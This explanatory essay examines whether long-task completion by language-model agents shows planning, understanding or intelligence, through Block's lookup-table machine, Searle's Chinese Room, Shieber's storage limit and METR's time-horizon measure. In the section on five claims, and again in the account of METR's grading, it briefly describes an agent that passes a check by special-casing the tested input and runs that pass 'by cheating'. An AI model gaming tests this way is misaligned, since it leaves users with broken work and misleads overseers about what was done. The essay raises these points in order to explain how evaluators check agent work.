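# Does completing long tasks show that an AI agent is intelligent?

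## What is claimed when an AI agent finishes a long task

Software engineers now usually use "AI agent" to mean a language model that a program runs repeatedly, so that the model can act on a computer, receive the results and continue until it stops. (A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives.) Such agents now finish software, research and mathematical tasks that take skilled people hours or days. Some people see planning, understanding or general intelligence in the finished work, while others see a narrower skill at getting certain kinds of work done. They disagree partly about the systems and partly about what the words mean, and the two disagreements are easy to confuse because people use the same finished task as evidence for several different claims.

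### How a coding agent fixes a bug

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to find out why customers with capital letters in their e-mail addresses cannot log in to a company's website. The cause, which nobody has found yet, is that the site changes "Anna" to "anna" when a customer registers but not when she logs in, so the two addresses never match.

The OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) that in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the software around the model first assembles a prompt. The prompt holds general instructions, a list of tools (one runs commands, another searches the web), the rules on which files the agent may change, the current folder and, last, the user's request. The model's response then contains either a tool call or a final message to the user. Here the first response would probably be a call to search the code for the word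 "login". The model cannot run that search itself, so the surrounding software runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the full text back to the model.

In its next response, the model requests the contents of a file that the search found. In the one after that, it runs the website's existing tests, which all pass because none of them includes a capital letter. The model then writes a test that does, and it fails. The model changes one line of the log-in code and runs the tests again, and they all pass. Its final message reports the repair and contains no tool request, so the loop stops.

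The loop ends when the model produces a message without a tool request. That message may be a correct report, a mistaken one or a question for the user, so the loop can end even if Anna cannot log in.

The model is also stateless, which means that it keeps no memory of its own from one step to the next, as the programmer Simon Willison explains in *How coding agents work*. The software sends back the record each time, and this record, together with the changed files, connects the tenth step of the repair with the first. An agent may make hundreds of tool requests in one run, so the record can outgrow the context window, the largest amount of text that the model can process at once. Codex then replaces the record with a shorter version.

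Engineers call the software around the model the harness, or sometimes the scaffold. It supplies the tools, the memory, the prompts and the rules of the loop. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness", where "LLM" stands for large language model. A finished task is therefore the work of both, and changing the harness can change the result. In the textbook's example, language models that had failed to coordinate in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, played reasonably once the system included explicit reasoning and verification steps. Relying on a harness need not count against the machine. Some philosophers hold that a notebook a person reliably consults is part of that person's thinking, and a harness could have the same standing. In that case, the ability belongs to the whole system and should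 not be credited to the model alone.

### Long tasks, plans and understanding

A long task is a piece of work that would take a skilled person hours or more and that can't be split into independent parts. Length here means human working time, the unit of the "time horizon" figures that evaluators publish for new models. The log-in repair might take a programmer half an hour, so it is not a long task. Fixing a hundred unrelated log-in faults would fill a week, but that is a hundred short tasks. Desai (2026) gives two examples of long tasks in *SWE-Marathon*, a talk on testing coding agents with whole projects: building the workplace chat program Slack from scratch, and writing a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. In work like this, an early decision constrains thousands of later lines of code.

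Planning means choosing what to do now by representing later steps and their consequences. The coding agent planned if it wrote the failing test because it would need that test to judge its repair. Execution means carrying out a known plan without error. If the programmer had given the agent a list of forty places in the code and the exact change to make in each, it would only have had to execute, though making forty changes without error is a real accomplishment.

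Understanding something means grasping how it works well enough to answer and act correctly when circumstances change. Someone who understands the log-in fault will immediately suspect the password-reset page too. A world model is narrower. It is an internal representation that a system can use to predict what its actions will do. With a good one, an agent could predict before running anything that its repair will let Anna in but lock out a customer whose address an older version of the site had stored with capital letters. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish a weak sense of the term, in which researchers can read the state of the world from the network's internal activity, from a strong sense, which also requires the representation to be coherent, influence what the system does and carry over to new situations.

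### Five claims from one repair

After the repair, somebody might say any of the following:

1. It did this task.
2. It can do tasks of this kind.
3. It planned.
4. It understood.
5. It is intelligent, or it is an agent.

People slide down this list easily, since in a human colleague the items usually come together. A programmer who repairs the log-in page can normally repair similar pages and explain what was wrong. Whether they also come together in a language-model agent is a matter for evidence. (Nor is the list a strict logical ladder: a system could understand a fault perfectly well and still bungle the repair.)

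To know whether the agent did this task, someone has to check the website. The agent's closing message is not enough, and passing tests may not be either, because an agent could pass the new test by adding a line that accepts only the address used in that test. Desai raises the same problem for whole projects, where a checker has to tell a working program from a convincing shortcut. If a range of addresses now works, the claim that the agent did the task is secure, and that may be the only claim that matters to the company.

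Showing that the agent can do tasks of this kind requires testing it on a sample of comparable faults, in code that did not appear in the model's training text, and measuring its success rate. A single success could be luck, or the recall of a published repair. A single failure proves little too, as van Duijn and colleagues point out, because the format of the prompt can hide an ability. It is harder to decide which tasks count as the same kind. Van Duijn and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden sentence was likely English and 13% of the time when it was unlikely. The decoding procedure is the same in both cases, and most people would have called this one kind of task. Later models do much better on such puzzles, though the probability of the answer still affects their accuracy. Test results therefore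 support a claim about a kind of task only for the range of cases tested.

Even a perfect success rate does not show that the agent planned. Programming manuals recommend reading, testing, editing and testing again, and a system could follow that routine from habit. Some long work requires little looking ahead. An agent could spend a day running a program, fixing the first error it reports and running it again. Codex has a tool called "update_plan", which the model uses to write down its intended steps. The list shows that the model can produce a plan, but not that the plan guided its edits. To show that, a tester would have to alter the list halfway through and see whether the later actions change, or find representations of the later steps inside the network and interfere with them.

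Van Duijn and colleagues divide such evidence into behavioural (what the system does), representational (what information its internal activity carries) and mechanistic (whether that information affects what it does), and they consider mechanistic evidence the strongest. Their survey of research on world models and understanding found little evidence about the internal workings of language models, and almost none about those of agents carrying out tasks. For now, claims that an agent planned its way through a long task are therefore based mostly on its behaviour.

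A plan can rest on a false picture of how things work, so testing understanding also requires changing the circumstances. One could ask the agent about the password page, or give it a site where capital letters in names do matter and the right repair is to leave the comparison alone. Language models have failed simpler tests of this sort. Van Duijn and colleagues report that performance dropped sharply when researchers moved familiar arithmetic from base 10 to base 9, and that models could define a rhyme scheme correctly and then fail to apply it in a way that no person who knew the definition would. These experiments used models without a harness, some of them now old, so they do not settle how a current agent would perform, but they do show that a correct explanation is weak evidence of understanding. An agent has one advantage over those models, because it runs its code and sees the error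 if the code is wrong. According to the textbook, this provides some of the contact between words and the world that sceptics had asked for, but there is no known study of whether it changes what the model represents.

Even if the agent passes all of these tests, whether it is intelligent, or an agent in a richer sense than the engineers', depends on what those words mean. People have long argued about these questions while using the words in different senses.

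### An old embarrassment

The computer scientist Carl Hewitt remarked at a workshop in the 1990s that the question "what is an agent?" embarrassed researchers in agent-based computing just as "what is intelligence?" embarrassed those in mainstream AI. Wooldridge and Jennings reported the remark in *Intelligent Agents* (1995) and worried that "agent" could become a "noise" term. They distinguished a weak and a strong use of the word. In the weak use, an agent is a program that works without direct human intervention, communicates with other agents, responds to its surroundings and takes some initiative. In the strong use, people also design or describe the program in mental terms, such as belief and intention.

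Mental terms are easy to apply, however. Wooldridge and Jennings quote the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, who observed that one can coherently describe a light switch as a cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to. This description fits everything the switch does, but it is useless because we know a simpler account of how a switch works. By that standard, describing the log-in repair in terms of beliefs and intentions is justified only if the description explains or predicts something that a plainer one does not.

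Thirty years later, engineers had more or less agreed on a definition for their own purposes. Willison (2025), in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, recalls gathering 211 definitions on Twitter before he accepted this one: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The "goal" mainly means that the loop has a stopping condition. By this definition, our coding agent was an agent before it repaired anything, and it would still have been one if it had failed. Willison adds that people have agency in a fuller sense, because they form their own goals and answer for what they do, and that AI agents can do neither. Philosophers have even stricter definitions. "It is an agent" can therefore be true simply because of how the system was built, or it can be a very strong claim, and a finished task is poor evidence for either.

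### What intelligence might require

Some people define intelligence as what a system can do. Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to answer the question of whether machines can think with a test of behaviour fits this definition, as does the view of the psychologists Hambrick and Burgoyne that the ability to solve problems is "the essence of intelligence". On this view, finishing a wide enough range of tasks would show that an agent is intelligent, and people would only have to agree on how wide the range must be.

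Others, including the AI researcher François Chollet, define intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By this definition, a finished task is weak evidence of intelligence until we know how much practice and built-in knowledge went into it. For example, a beginner who works out the log-in fault from a manual would show more intelligence than a model whose training text contained many similar repairs.

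A third group holds that intelligence requires the right inner processes. The philosopher John Searle imagined a person who answers questions in fluent Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding any Chinese. He concluded that manipulating symbols is not enough to grasp what they mean. Some opponents reply that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts, which a system can learn from text.

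The philosopher Luciano Floridi agrees with Searle that the machines don't understand anything, but he argues in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023) that language models are a new form of agency, able to act successfully and even improve without being intelligent. For Floridi, the finished repair is real and effective action, but it is an error to infer a mind from it.

Chai and Railton (2025), by contrast, argue in *Agency in Humans and AI* that agency and intelligence develop together. In their account, an agent acts expecting some outcome, and when the outcome differs, it can correct its picture of the world. They say this is how intelligence arose in animals and how artificial systems can become more intelligent. They treat agency as a matter of degree, with planning as one of several capacities that make it up, and think even a robot vacuum cleaner has a little.

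Floridi's disagreement with Chai and Railton is largely about the word "intelligence". Floridi uses it to include a grasp of meaning, while Chai and Railton use it for flexible problem-solving, which Floridi could grant to a machine without changing his position. *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* argues nearly the reverse of Floridi's view, accepting that such systems have some intelligence but doubting that they are agents. The disagreement also includes the factual question of whether the agent learned anything from repairing the log-in page. During the run, the results of its actions are added to the prompt, but they change the model itself only if its developers later use the record for training.

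Floridi argues that a result reveals little about how it was produced. In an interview with Public Seminar (2025), he compares AI to a dishwasher. A visitor who finds clean dishes cannot tell whether a person or a machine washed them, and so learns "nothing" about the process from the result. He also imagines a machine that assembles an enormous jigsaw of a famous painting. Onlookers see the picture emerge and credit the machine with recognising it, but the machine only matches the shapes of blank pieces.

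A single finished task doesn't seem to show how an agent did it, but many tasks under varied conditions may. Warped wooden spoons, for example, suggest that a dishwasher washed them. Asking someone who assembled a jigsaw what a missing piece showed can help reveal whether they looked at the picture or only matched shapes. People who think intelligence is what a system can do will expect enough tests of this kind to settle whether an agent is intelligent, though Searle would deny that any number of them could.

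## Ned Block's lookup-table machine

Alan Turing made the best-known proposal for using tests of behaviour to settle whether a machine is intelligent. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) called the question "Can machines think?" "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) reports that GPT-4 reached that mark in 2023.

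Turing cared about whether a machine could pass the test. He didn't think failing would show much, because a machine might think in a very different way from a person. To people who suspected that a machine might merely repeat things, he replied that an interrogator can question it as examiners question a student in an oral examination, to find out whether the student understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, the interrogator asks a sonnet's writer why it compares someone to a summer's day and not a spring day, and the writer replies that "a spring day" wouldn't scan.

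### A machine that stores every conversation

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), described a machine that would survive any such examination without having a thought in its head. He first repaired Turing's test, which depends too much on the judges. In the 1960s people had confided in a simple program that picked out words such as "father" and replied with a stock question. Block therefore dropped the judge and considered a definition: intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might say. (By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than other people.)

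A person can type only a limited amount in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is enormous but finite. Suppose a large team of programmers goes through all of them and keeps those in which the second speaker always makes sense. The team might give the replies some character by choosing what Block's Aunt Bertha would have said. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the interrogator answers, the machine does the same with the three sentences so far and types a fourth.

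According to Block, this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of the pun. His argument runs as follows:

1. If intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to anything, then whatever has this capacity is intelligent.
2. A machine that looks up every reply could have this capacity.
3. Such a machine would not be intelligent.
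4. Therefore intelligence is not the capacity to reply sensibly to anything. It depends partly on how a system produces its replies.

Block calls the view that the inner process matters "psychologism". His modest version excludes one kind of process but doesn't require every intelligent being to think as people do, so Martians with quite different inner workings could still be intelligent. The machine lacks a certain "richness" of processing, though Block admits he cannot say much about what this richness is.

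The argument depends mostly on the third premise. A critic could object that Block has given "intelligent" a new meaning. Block answers with the story of Jones, who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other's board, so in effect they are playing each other. Anyone who learns this stops calling him a genius, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of "intelligent" already allows facts about method to overturn a judgement based on results. Similarly, when a coding agent reproduces a published repair from memory, the repair shows the skill of whoever first wrote it.

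However, Jones's behaviour would also reveal his trick if he had to play one grandmaster alone. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. Block stipulates that the machine's replies are sensible for the full hour, so the revealing behaviour would have to be something else, perhaps its silence when the stored conversations run out. Block considered the time limit and did not think it mattered, because people have limits too and could not keep up a conversation for five hundred years.

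### A table for a task of 200 steps

Block extended his machine to robots by arguing that sense organs can deliver only a finite number of distinguishable inputs in a finite time. The same limit clearly applies to a language-model agent, because it receives only text of limited length. We can therefore imagine an agent that is a table, where each row has a possible history so far in the left column and the next command in the right.

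Suppose a task takes 200 steps, and at each step the agent might observe any of ten things, such as a passing test, a particular error or a missing file. There are ten possible histories after one step, a hundred after two and 10^200 after 200. The agent's own commands add no branches, because the table fixes one command for each history. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so a table that stored one entry per atom would run out of atoms at about step 80. Ten observations per step is a low estimate, because the output of a single command can run to thousands of characters. Block made a similar count for his own machine and got 10^1500 conversations.

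A real model would run out of storage for the table much sooner. The largest version of Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, has 70 billion parameters (the numbers set by training), according to Millière and Buckner. At 16 bits each, these hold about 10^12 bits. Even with one bit per entry, the table would be full after twelve steps, and a model ten times as large would reach only step thirteen. A language model that can finish a 200-step task whichever way events turn out is therefore not looking up whole histories.

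But a single finished task doesn't show that the agent could have coped if events had turned out differently. One run follows one history, and storing that takes 200 entries. If a tester always sets the same task from the same starting point, and nothing random happens, a memorised list of commands will succeed every time. A thousand published tasks of this length would need only 200,000 entries. In some long tasks, the history hardly matters. An agent that works through one error after another may need only the latest error message, and a table with ten entries could handle ten kinds of error, however many steps the work takes. A task's length is evidence against lookup when the right action depends on earlier events and the tester has varied those events.

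The impossibility of building the machine does not weaken Block's argument as he intended it. He was attacking a definition, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. But people who watch an agent finish a task usually want to know what explains its success. A lookup table is conceivable, but it is a bad explanation because it would require more storage than the universe can provide.

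### Shieber's limit on storage

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber used this point to defend Turing's test in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007). He agrees that Block's machine is conceivable and would not be intelligent. He therefore adds to the definition the condition that the machine must be able to reply sensibly to anything without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. This is a condition on what happens inside the machine, and Block had already said that anyone who adds such a condition has accepted psychologism. Shieber answers that a test of behaviour can reveal whether a machine meets the condition.

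He first explains how a sample of conversations can be evidence of a general capacity. If 75 of 100 darts thrown at random at a black board land on a red patch, the patch probably covers at least half of the board. Similarly, a machine that can handle less than half of all possible conversations has a probability of at most about e^(−*k*/16) of replying sensibly in 75% of *k* conversations drawn at random. That is about 1 in 500 for a hundred conversations and 1 in 10^27 for a thousand. Computer scientists use the term "interactive proof" for procedures in which someone asks random questions until a bluffer has a negligible chance of passing by luck.

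A table that covers half of all possible conversations has to grow exponentially as the conversations get longer. Shieber estimates that the universe can store at most 10^200 bits on a generous estimate, and about 10^120 on a better one from the physics of gravity. The table exceeds the generous limit once the conversations contain about 670 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 10^200. English carries roughly one bit per character, so 670 bits is about 140 words, or less than a minute of talk. Even if the limit were 10^1000 times higher, conversations of 800 words would be long enough to exceed it. A table for the agent with ten possible observations per step would exceed the 10^120-bit limit after 120 steps.

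Shieber's reasoning seems sound to me against Block's machine, provided that the tester chooses at random. He points out that a transcript of a successful test should convince only the person who chose the questions, because a demonstrator who knows what the program handles well can produce an equally impressive transcript. The same is true of a video of an agent building an app. Random testing is also harder with agents, because nobody has a list of all possible software tasks to draw from.

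Shieber is also explicit that he has answered only Block's objection, and that some other argument against the test might succeed. A compact process need not be an understanding one. A pocket calculator can add any two eight-digit numbers, a job for which a table would need about 10^16 entries, and it does so with a small circuit. Few people would say that it understands addition. Block had a more extravagant example: a computer that works out what you would say by simulating your neurons. It could continue for a decade with the same equipment that it needs for an hour, so the limit on storage would not exclude it, and Block suggested that it arguably does not think. (He later told Shieber that suggestions of this kind went too far.)

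### Searle's room

Searle (1980) argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that no program, compact or not, is enough for understanding. He aimed the argument most directly at a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. Given a story in which a man receives a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying, such a program could answer that the man did not eat the hamburger, although the story never mentions this.

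In the Chinese Room thought experiment, Searle imagines that he has three batches of Chinese writing (background information, a story and some questions) and a rule book in English that lets him answer the questions by matching the symbols by their shapes. He also answers questions about English stories, and the two sets of answers seem equally good to people outside. He understands only the English, even though he has everything that the program gives a computer.

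Searle's objection is separate from Block's. Block's machine fails because its processing is too simple, so a richer program might succeed. Searle's objection applies however rich the rule book is, and Shieber's limit on storage doesn't affect it. Block thinks that some systems made of symbol-manipulating parts are intelligent, if the causal relations among their states mirror those among our mental states. That is close to functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, not by the material that plays it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* identifies functionalism as the target of Searle's wider argument.

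Searle's critics often reply that the man in the room is only a part, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. This "systems reply" resembles crediting an agent's work to the model and the harness together. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Some critics respond that he would then contain a second system that does. Searle finds this absurd because the supposed second system knows only that one squiggle follows another. He adds that a stomach also processes information under some description, and nobody thinks it understands anything.

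Searle moves too quickly from "the man does not understand" to "nothing in the man understands". For example, something in a person regulates body temperature, although the person may have no idea how to do it. But Searle is right that good answers can't prove that the second system understands, because the dispute is about whether good answers are enough. I doubt the example can settle that dispute.

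The "robot reply" proposes putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and arms, so that its symbols are causally connected to things. Searle first notes that anyone who makes this reply concedes his main point, that manipulating symbols is not enough. He then changes the story so that, without his knowing it, some of the Chinese symbols come from the camera and some of his answers move the arms. He still understands no more than before.

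A language-model agent with tools is in much the same position as Searle's robot, because it sends commands and receives their results as text. By Searle's reasoning, tools don't answer his objection, since a person in the room could follow the rules through the whole log-in repair without learning that customers exist.

They do make a difference for people who think that meaning depends on causal contact with things. Schank's program had no contact with hamburgers, but a coding agent edits the line of code it writes about and sees the error if the edit is wrong. In software, a symbol can be closely connected to the thing it stands for, although Anna and the other customers remain outside the software. These people therefore have a better reason to credit the agent with some grasp of code than to credit a chatbot with a grasp of restaurants. Searle would not be persuaded, because he thinks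 that understanding requires causal powers equal to those of a brain, and a command line doesn't supply them.

Searle's objection also gives no way to predict which tasks an agent will fail. He accepts that we would find it irresistible to attribute a mind to a robot that behaved like us, until we learnt that it was running a formal program. A company doesn't need to consider the Chinese Room to find out whether its agent can also repair the password page.

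### Between lookup and a general method

The company does need to know how far the agent relies on memory. Programmers wrote the replies of Block's machine and the rules of Schank's program, but a language model develops its method through training, and nobody can read that method off the finished network. Millière and Buckner suggest assuming that a model is like Block's machine and then looking for evidence against this. They think that models do more than retrieve text, but the assumption is reasonable because networks are very good at memorising. Researchers have trained them to give the right answers to millions of examples that were labelled at random, so there was no rule to discover. A model that saw the test questions in training could likewise answer them from memory.

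A lookup table cannot go beyond its entries, so researchers can test for one with cases it could not contain. Yetman (2025) discusses two such experiments in *Representation in large language models*. In one, researchers trained a network called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or any description of the board. They then trained it again with a quarter of the possible game tree missing and tested it on games from the whole tree. It made legal moves 99.98% of the time, compared with 99.99% when nothing was missing.

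The other experiment gave a language model sixty examples pairing numerical colour codes with colour names, then asked it to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. The researchers then rotated the whole colour scheme, which made every pairing new but preserved the relations among the colours, and the model scored 36%. With randomly shuffled pairs it scored 13%. A score of 36% is low, but a table of memorised pairs should have done as badly with the rotated colours as with the shuffled ones.

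Some methods fall between a strict table and a general rule. A program that has stored the French for "kitten" might translate "kitty" correctly because the two words share letters. Some critics think that language models work by this kind of approximate retrieval. Yetman replies that such a program has learnt to represent features of its input, so it is no longer just a table. That seems right, but the features may be the wrong ones. The same program would also translate "kit" as a young cat, even in a sentence about tools. We would learn more about how it works from that mistake than from its correct translation of "kitty".

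A single model may use several methods. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe a hierarchy that runs from memorised fragments through rules of thumb to compact procedures that cover many cases, and they recommend asking which of these a model uses for a given task. The mix of methods can also change during training. In "grokking", a network seems for a long time to only memorise its examples, then abruptly begins to solve new ones, usually while its internal workings become simpler. An agent on a long task could easily recall a standard command at one step and work something out at the next.

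For the log-in repair, testers could start with a published fault and change it in steps. They might rename everything in the code, then rewrite the site in another programming language, and finally use a site where capital letters are supposed to matter. An agent that had memorised the repair word for word would fail at the first change. One that relied on resemblance to familiar faults might handle the new names but then apply the usual repair to the last site, where it is wrong. An agent with a general method should cope with all three changes.

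Yetman argues that even then, behaviour alone cannot prove which method a system used. He imagines Maha, who is driving home by a memorised route when her partner asks her to collect the children from school. She has never driven there from where she is, but she arrives home with them. She may have used a map in her head, tried every street, or followed a habit of turning right that happens to lead to the school. An observer could detect the habit by blocking a road, or the search by timing the journey. But to confirm that she used a map, the observer would have to find it in her head and see whether altering it changes her route. Researchers can now attempt that experiment inside a neural network.

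## METR's time horizon

Most public arguments about AI agents rely on behaviour that testers can measure without looking inside the network. The best-known measure comes from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. METR expresses an agent's ability as a length of time, the "time horizon", and plots it against the model's release date. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers, engineers and businesspeople keep reposting this chart, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR measures whether agents can do certain kinds of task, but many people who share the chart take it to support the much larger claim that AI is becoming more capable in general.

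### From timed people to a fitted curve

Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). An agent's 50% time horizon is how long people typically take to do tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing.

METR first times people on the tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and they work as fast as they can. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If two people needed 2 hours and 8 hours, the geometric mean is 4 hours, while the ordinary average is 5. METR could not get usable times for 29% of the tasks in its January 2026 suite, as Nguyen and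 Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, so it uses an expert's estimate for those.

METR then puts the model in a harness, which it adjusts on a small separate set of tasks, and starts six independent runs of every task in the main set. A program marks each run as a pass or a fail, and reviewers look for runs that passed by cheating. Each run also has a limit on time and on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. An agent that runs out of tokens may fail a task it would have finished with a higher limit, so METR checks whether the limit was high enough. The measured horizon therefore depends on the harness and the limits as well as the model.

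METR now has a list of human times and success rates, and it fits a logistic curve to them:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *p* is the predicted chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50% whatever β is. The formula gives an 80% horizon of *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

Suppose an agent attempts equal numbers of tasks at four lengths. It passes 95% of runs on 15-minute tasks, 75% on one-hour tasks, 40% on four-hour tasks and 10% on 16-hour tasks. The curve that makes these results most probable has an *h* of about 2 hours 41 minutes and a β of about 1.2. It predicts a 77% success rate on one-hour tasks, close to the 75% observed. The agent's 80% horizon is about 51 minutes. Both *h* and the 80% horizon are read off the curve, and neither matches the length of any task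 the agent attempted.

METR's actual calculation also gives less weight to tasks that resemble one another. To find the margin of error, METR draws new random samples of task groups, tasks and runs many times, and refits the curve each time. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

### From four minutes to a working week

In the March 2025 paper, the models of the time almost always succeeded at tasks that took people less than four minutes, but at fewer than one in ten tasks that took more than about four hours. The longest horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. A January 2026 revision expanded the task suite from about 170 tasks to 228. When METR (2026) recalculated the horizons of 14 models, the new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals.

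GPT-4, from 2023, has an estimated horizon of four minutes. GPT-5 reached about 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 followed in December with 4 hours 49 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 with about 12 hours.

By then the agents were passing most of the suite, and in May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the new suite includes far longer tasks and that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal also reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

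Doubling every seven months means growing about 3.3 times a year, and doubling every 3.6 months means growing about ten times. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January revision, had already put the growth at ten times a year. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) took up a sizable share of spending on computing power. The November figure shows no slowdown yet. Even Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, underestimated the pace. In January she predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, when Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

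The individual figures are rough, however. The 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for Opus 4.5, and from 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. When an agent passes nearly every task, there are few failures to help fit the curve, so a handful of tasks can change the result a lot. In a March 2026 research note, METR recalculated the Opus 4.6 figure without the roughly 15% of tasks that are publicly available, and it fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR thinks the drop mostly reflects Opus 4.6's strength at a few tasks that involve optimising a program. Training on the public tasks could also have raised the original figure, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

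The human times are uncertain too. In its note, METR estimates that 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. A task that an expert estimates at 40 hours could therefore easily take 10. Most of the human times in the November suite are estimates.

Some of these errors raise the horizon and others lower it. The longest times in a noisy list tend to be exaggerated, and METR suggests in its note that correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though it cannot rule out a reduction of 60% or none. On the other hand, METR averages only successful human attempts. If one engineer finishes in 5 hours and three others give up after 8, the task counts as 5 hours long. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts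 raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

In the same reanalysis, the doubling time moved by less than 10% under every variation. This is because doubling all the human times also doubles every model's horizon, so the ratio between any two models' horizons stays the same. Only an error that grows or shrinks with the length of the task can distort the trend. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have introduced such an error by timing stronger engineers on the harder tasks, but there is no way to check this with the public data. The growth over many years is therefore better established than the horizon of any one model. The most recent doubling time is less certain because it depends on the longest tasks, where the human times are least reliable.

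### Common misreadings

The hours in a 40-hour horizon measure how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works without help. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Agents often write code in one go that a person would write and revise, and they need to look up fewer things.

A 40-hour time horizon also doesn't mean that a company can hand over any task shorter than 40 hours. In a note for METR, a main author on the 2025 paper points out that some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, particularly where mistakes are costly and hard to spot. Doubling the horizon doesn't halve the human labour either, because an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each intervention will take longer.

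METR also compares agents with newcomers. Its tasks are self-contained, so the people it times resemble a new hire or freelancer who has never seen the project. An engineer who knows the company's log-in code might repair it in ten minutes, while a newcomer could need an hour. An agent with a one-hour horizon would match the newcomer at that job.

The number applies to software, machine learning and cybersecurity. When METR used its method in other fields, horizons in mathematics were fairly similar, but those for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models had poor vision. The METR note put the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Such uneven ability is normal for AI agents, though it would be unusual in a person.

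### Toby Ord's half-life

The logistic curve is convenient, but METR does not derive it from an explanation of why agents fail. The philosopher Toby Ord offered one in 2025. He suggested that an agent may have the same chance of making a fatal mistake for each minute the work would take a human, however long the task is.

Let *s* be the chance of getting through one minute's worth without a fatal mistake. The chance for two minutes' worth is *s*², and for *t* minutes' worth it is *s*^*t*. At the 50% horizon, written T50, this chance equals one half, so *s* = 2^(−1/T50) and

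success = 2^(−*t*/T50)

Radioactive atoms decay by the same rule, with T50 as the half-life. The agent succeeds at a quarter of tasks twice as long as its horizon and at about one in a thousand tasks ten times as long. The longest task it can complete with success rate *p* is T50 × log₂(1/*p*), so the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 0.0145 times it. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would complete about 80% of 13-hour tasks and 99% of 35-minute tasks.

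The same arithmetic applies to an agent's steps. On a 200-step task with no chance to recover from a mistake, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 13% of its runs. At 99.9%, it finishes 82%. To finish half, it must average no more than one mistake in about 290 steps.

If Ord is right, the horizon grows tenfold whenever fatal mistakes become ten times rarer. Better planning, more careful execution, or noticing mistakes could all help make them rarer. An agent that repairs nine out of ten of its errors has ten times the horizon of one that repairs none, even if both make errors equally often. So the horizon can grow dramatically without any new kind of ability.

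METR's curve and Ord's can be hard to tell apart. For the imaginary agent with a horizon of 2 hours 41 minutes, they predict:

| Human time | Observed success | Logistic curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 95% | 94% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 75% | 77% | 77% |
| 4 hours | 40% | 38% | 36% |
| 16 hours | 10% | 11% | 2% |

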